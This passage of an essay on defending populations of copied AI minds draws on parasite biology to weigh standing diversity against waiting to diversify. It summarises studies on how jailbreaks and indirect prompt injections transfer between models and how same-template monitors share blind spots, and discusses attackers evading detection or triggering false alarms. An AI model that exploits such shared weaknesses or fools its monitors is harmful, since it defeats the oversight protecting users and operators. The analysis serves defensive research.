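*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, as well as models trained with different recipes. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse.) The researchers measured how vulnerable each model was to each prompt. The correlation in vulnerability between models from the same recipe was 0.81. After the researchers removed the effects of the general prompt type and the requested behaviour,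 it fell to 0.42, compared with 0.37 for models from different recipes.

So retraining a model changes which prompts work on it, and changing the recipe adds only a little more variety. But an attacker will use the prompts that work best. On the 10% of prompts that worked best against one model, another model from the same recipe was on average 93% as vulnerable, and a model from a different recipe was 92% as vulnerable.

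*Manifold of Failure* (2026) mapped where five models from three developers failed, using a grid of 625 regions. For each pair of models, the researchers took the regions where at least one failed and calculated the share where both did. This share was 48 to 55% for pairs of Anthropic's models and 53 to 69% for pairs from different developers. Buying minds from several companies would therefore not guarantee that they had different weaknesses. Adapting one base model for different tasks is probably the cheapest way to make variants, but *One Leak Away* (2025) found that attacks also carry over between models made this way.

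Attacks that defeat the strongest models seem to carry over best to other models. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which people tried to mislead AI agents through the material the agents read. The 44 attacks that worked on Claude Opus 4.5, one of the more robust models, succeeded 44 to 81% of the time on each of the other models. Attacks that worked on weak models mostly worked only on other weak models.

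Overlaps of this size would greatly reduce the value of standing diversity. If an attack on one template in the worked example also worked on half the copies of the other nine, it could reach 55% of all copies instead of 10%. Ten templates would then prevent only 9 percentage points of loss in the six-hour case, and the break-even probability would rise from 3.7% to 22%.

This is a bigger problem for standing diversity than for waiting, because a company that waits can test whether a variant resists the attack that just occurred. But the variant may still fail against a slightly different attack, and the attacker can keep experimenting too.

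### What waiting depends on

Waiting to diversify works only if someone notices the attack early. In the formula, halving the share of copies affected at detection reduces the loss as much as responding one doubling time sooner. Noticing the attack at 0.125% instead of 1% would reduce the six-hour loss from 64% to 8%. However, the formula assumes that an attack starts small and grows. An attacker who has practised in private on a stolen copy, as Bostrom and Shulman's argument allows, might strike every copy at once, leaving no early stage to detect. Only diversity already in place would help then.

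It may be possible to diversify copies before any of them is harmed. Aphids switch to sexual reproduction when the nights lengthen, weeks before the frost. For digital minds, a successful attack on a closely related model could give a similar early warning, because related models share many weaknesses.

The variants also have to differ in the weakness under attack. Giving ten minds different personalities doesn't protect them if the attacker breaks into the operating system they all run on. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that publishing brain emulation technology openly would probably make it safer if people can secure the computers that run emulations, but may be more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable. If it is unavoidable, diversifying the minds would protect them much less than diversifying the computers.

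Diversifying after an attack works only if the ability to diversify survives the attack. A water flea that *Pasteuria* has sterilised can no longer switch to sexual reproduction. A company would have the same problem if the staff who build, test and approve its variants were copies of the template under attack, and so would Shulman's government if all its bureaucrats were copies of one template. The people or programs in charge of the response should therefore not be copies of the attacked template, and they need stored variants that the attacker can't reach.

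The machinery that makes the changes also gives attackers another target. In Zhuang and colleagues' simulated network, this machinery increased the number of open ports from 5 to 12, although the constant changes made each port much harder to find.

Finally, attackers must not be able to evade detection. If copies of one template monitor each other, an attack that misleads one copy may also mislead its monitor. *Scaling sameness*, by the research group Gradient Institute, warns that similar AI agents can agree because they share a vulnerability, so they look most reliable when they have all failed together. It cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that both answered a question wrongly gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. If each question had four options, two models choosing at random among the three wrong options would agree only a third of the time.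 A company might therefore reasonably pay for diverse monitors even if all its workers are copies of one template.

Attackers must not be able to trigger the alarm falsely either. In the worked example, if each emergency deployment reduces a year's output by 0.5%, four false alarms a year cancel out everything the company saves by not running ten templates. An attacker might also set off the alarm to get the company to replace a well-tested template with a weaker one. In the charging network, the changes themselves interrupt service, so an attacker who could trigger them at will could disrupt charging that way alone.

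A more sensitive alarm catches attacks earlier but also produces more false alarms. Zhuang and colleagues argue that false alarms did little harm in their design, because each one caused only the kind of change the network was already making routinely. A false alarm might do more harm at a company that had never deployed a variant, because the change wouldn't be routine there.

### Where the comparison with water fleas fails

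Unlike a water flea, a company can prepare variants in advance. It could build and test several templates, store them safely, and keep running only the best one. This costs much less than running inferior templates every day. In the worked example, suppose the reserve costs 0.5% of output a year and cuts the response time from six hours to three. The loss from an attack then falls from 64% to 8%, so the reserve breaks even at a yearly attack probability of about 0.9%.

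The resting eggs in a pond's mud are also a kind of reserve, but they are untested against this year's parasites. A designer of digital minds can choose which variants to store, test them, and discard the ones that fail.

Designers who understand the weakness can also patch it in every copy and keep the population uniform, as in the reactive defence that Brumley and colleagues modelled. An animal can't rewrite its genes when it falls ill. The closest natural parallel is the tobacco plants that may have prepared the same general defences in all their offspring. If a patch is available within hours, there may be no reason to diversify. Variants are more useful when nobody can find the fault, which could easily happen in something as complicated as a mind.

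Unlike parasites, which only evolve, human or AI attackers can also plan. They can study a template before the first attack, find out what sets off the alarm, and wait. Reacting late is therefore more dangerous for copied minds than for a clone of *Daphnia*.

The models of conditional sex explain how a gene can spread even if the population gains nothing, whereas a designer would want the whole population of copies to do well. Competition among digital minds could likewise spread a template that is bad for the population, because the template that earns the most would be copied most, even if relying on it made the whole economy easier to attack.
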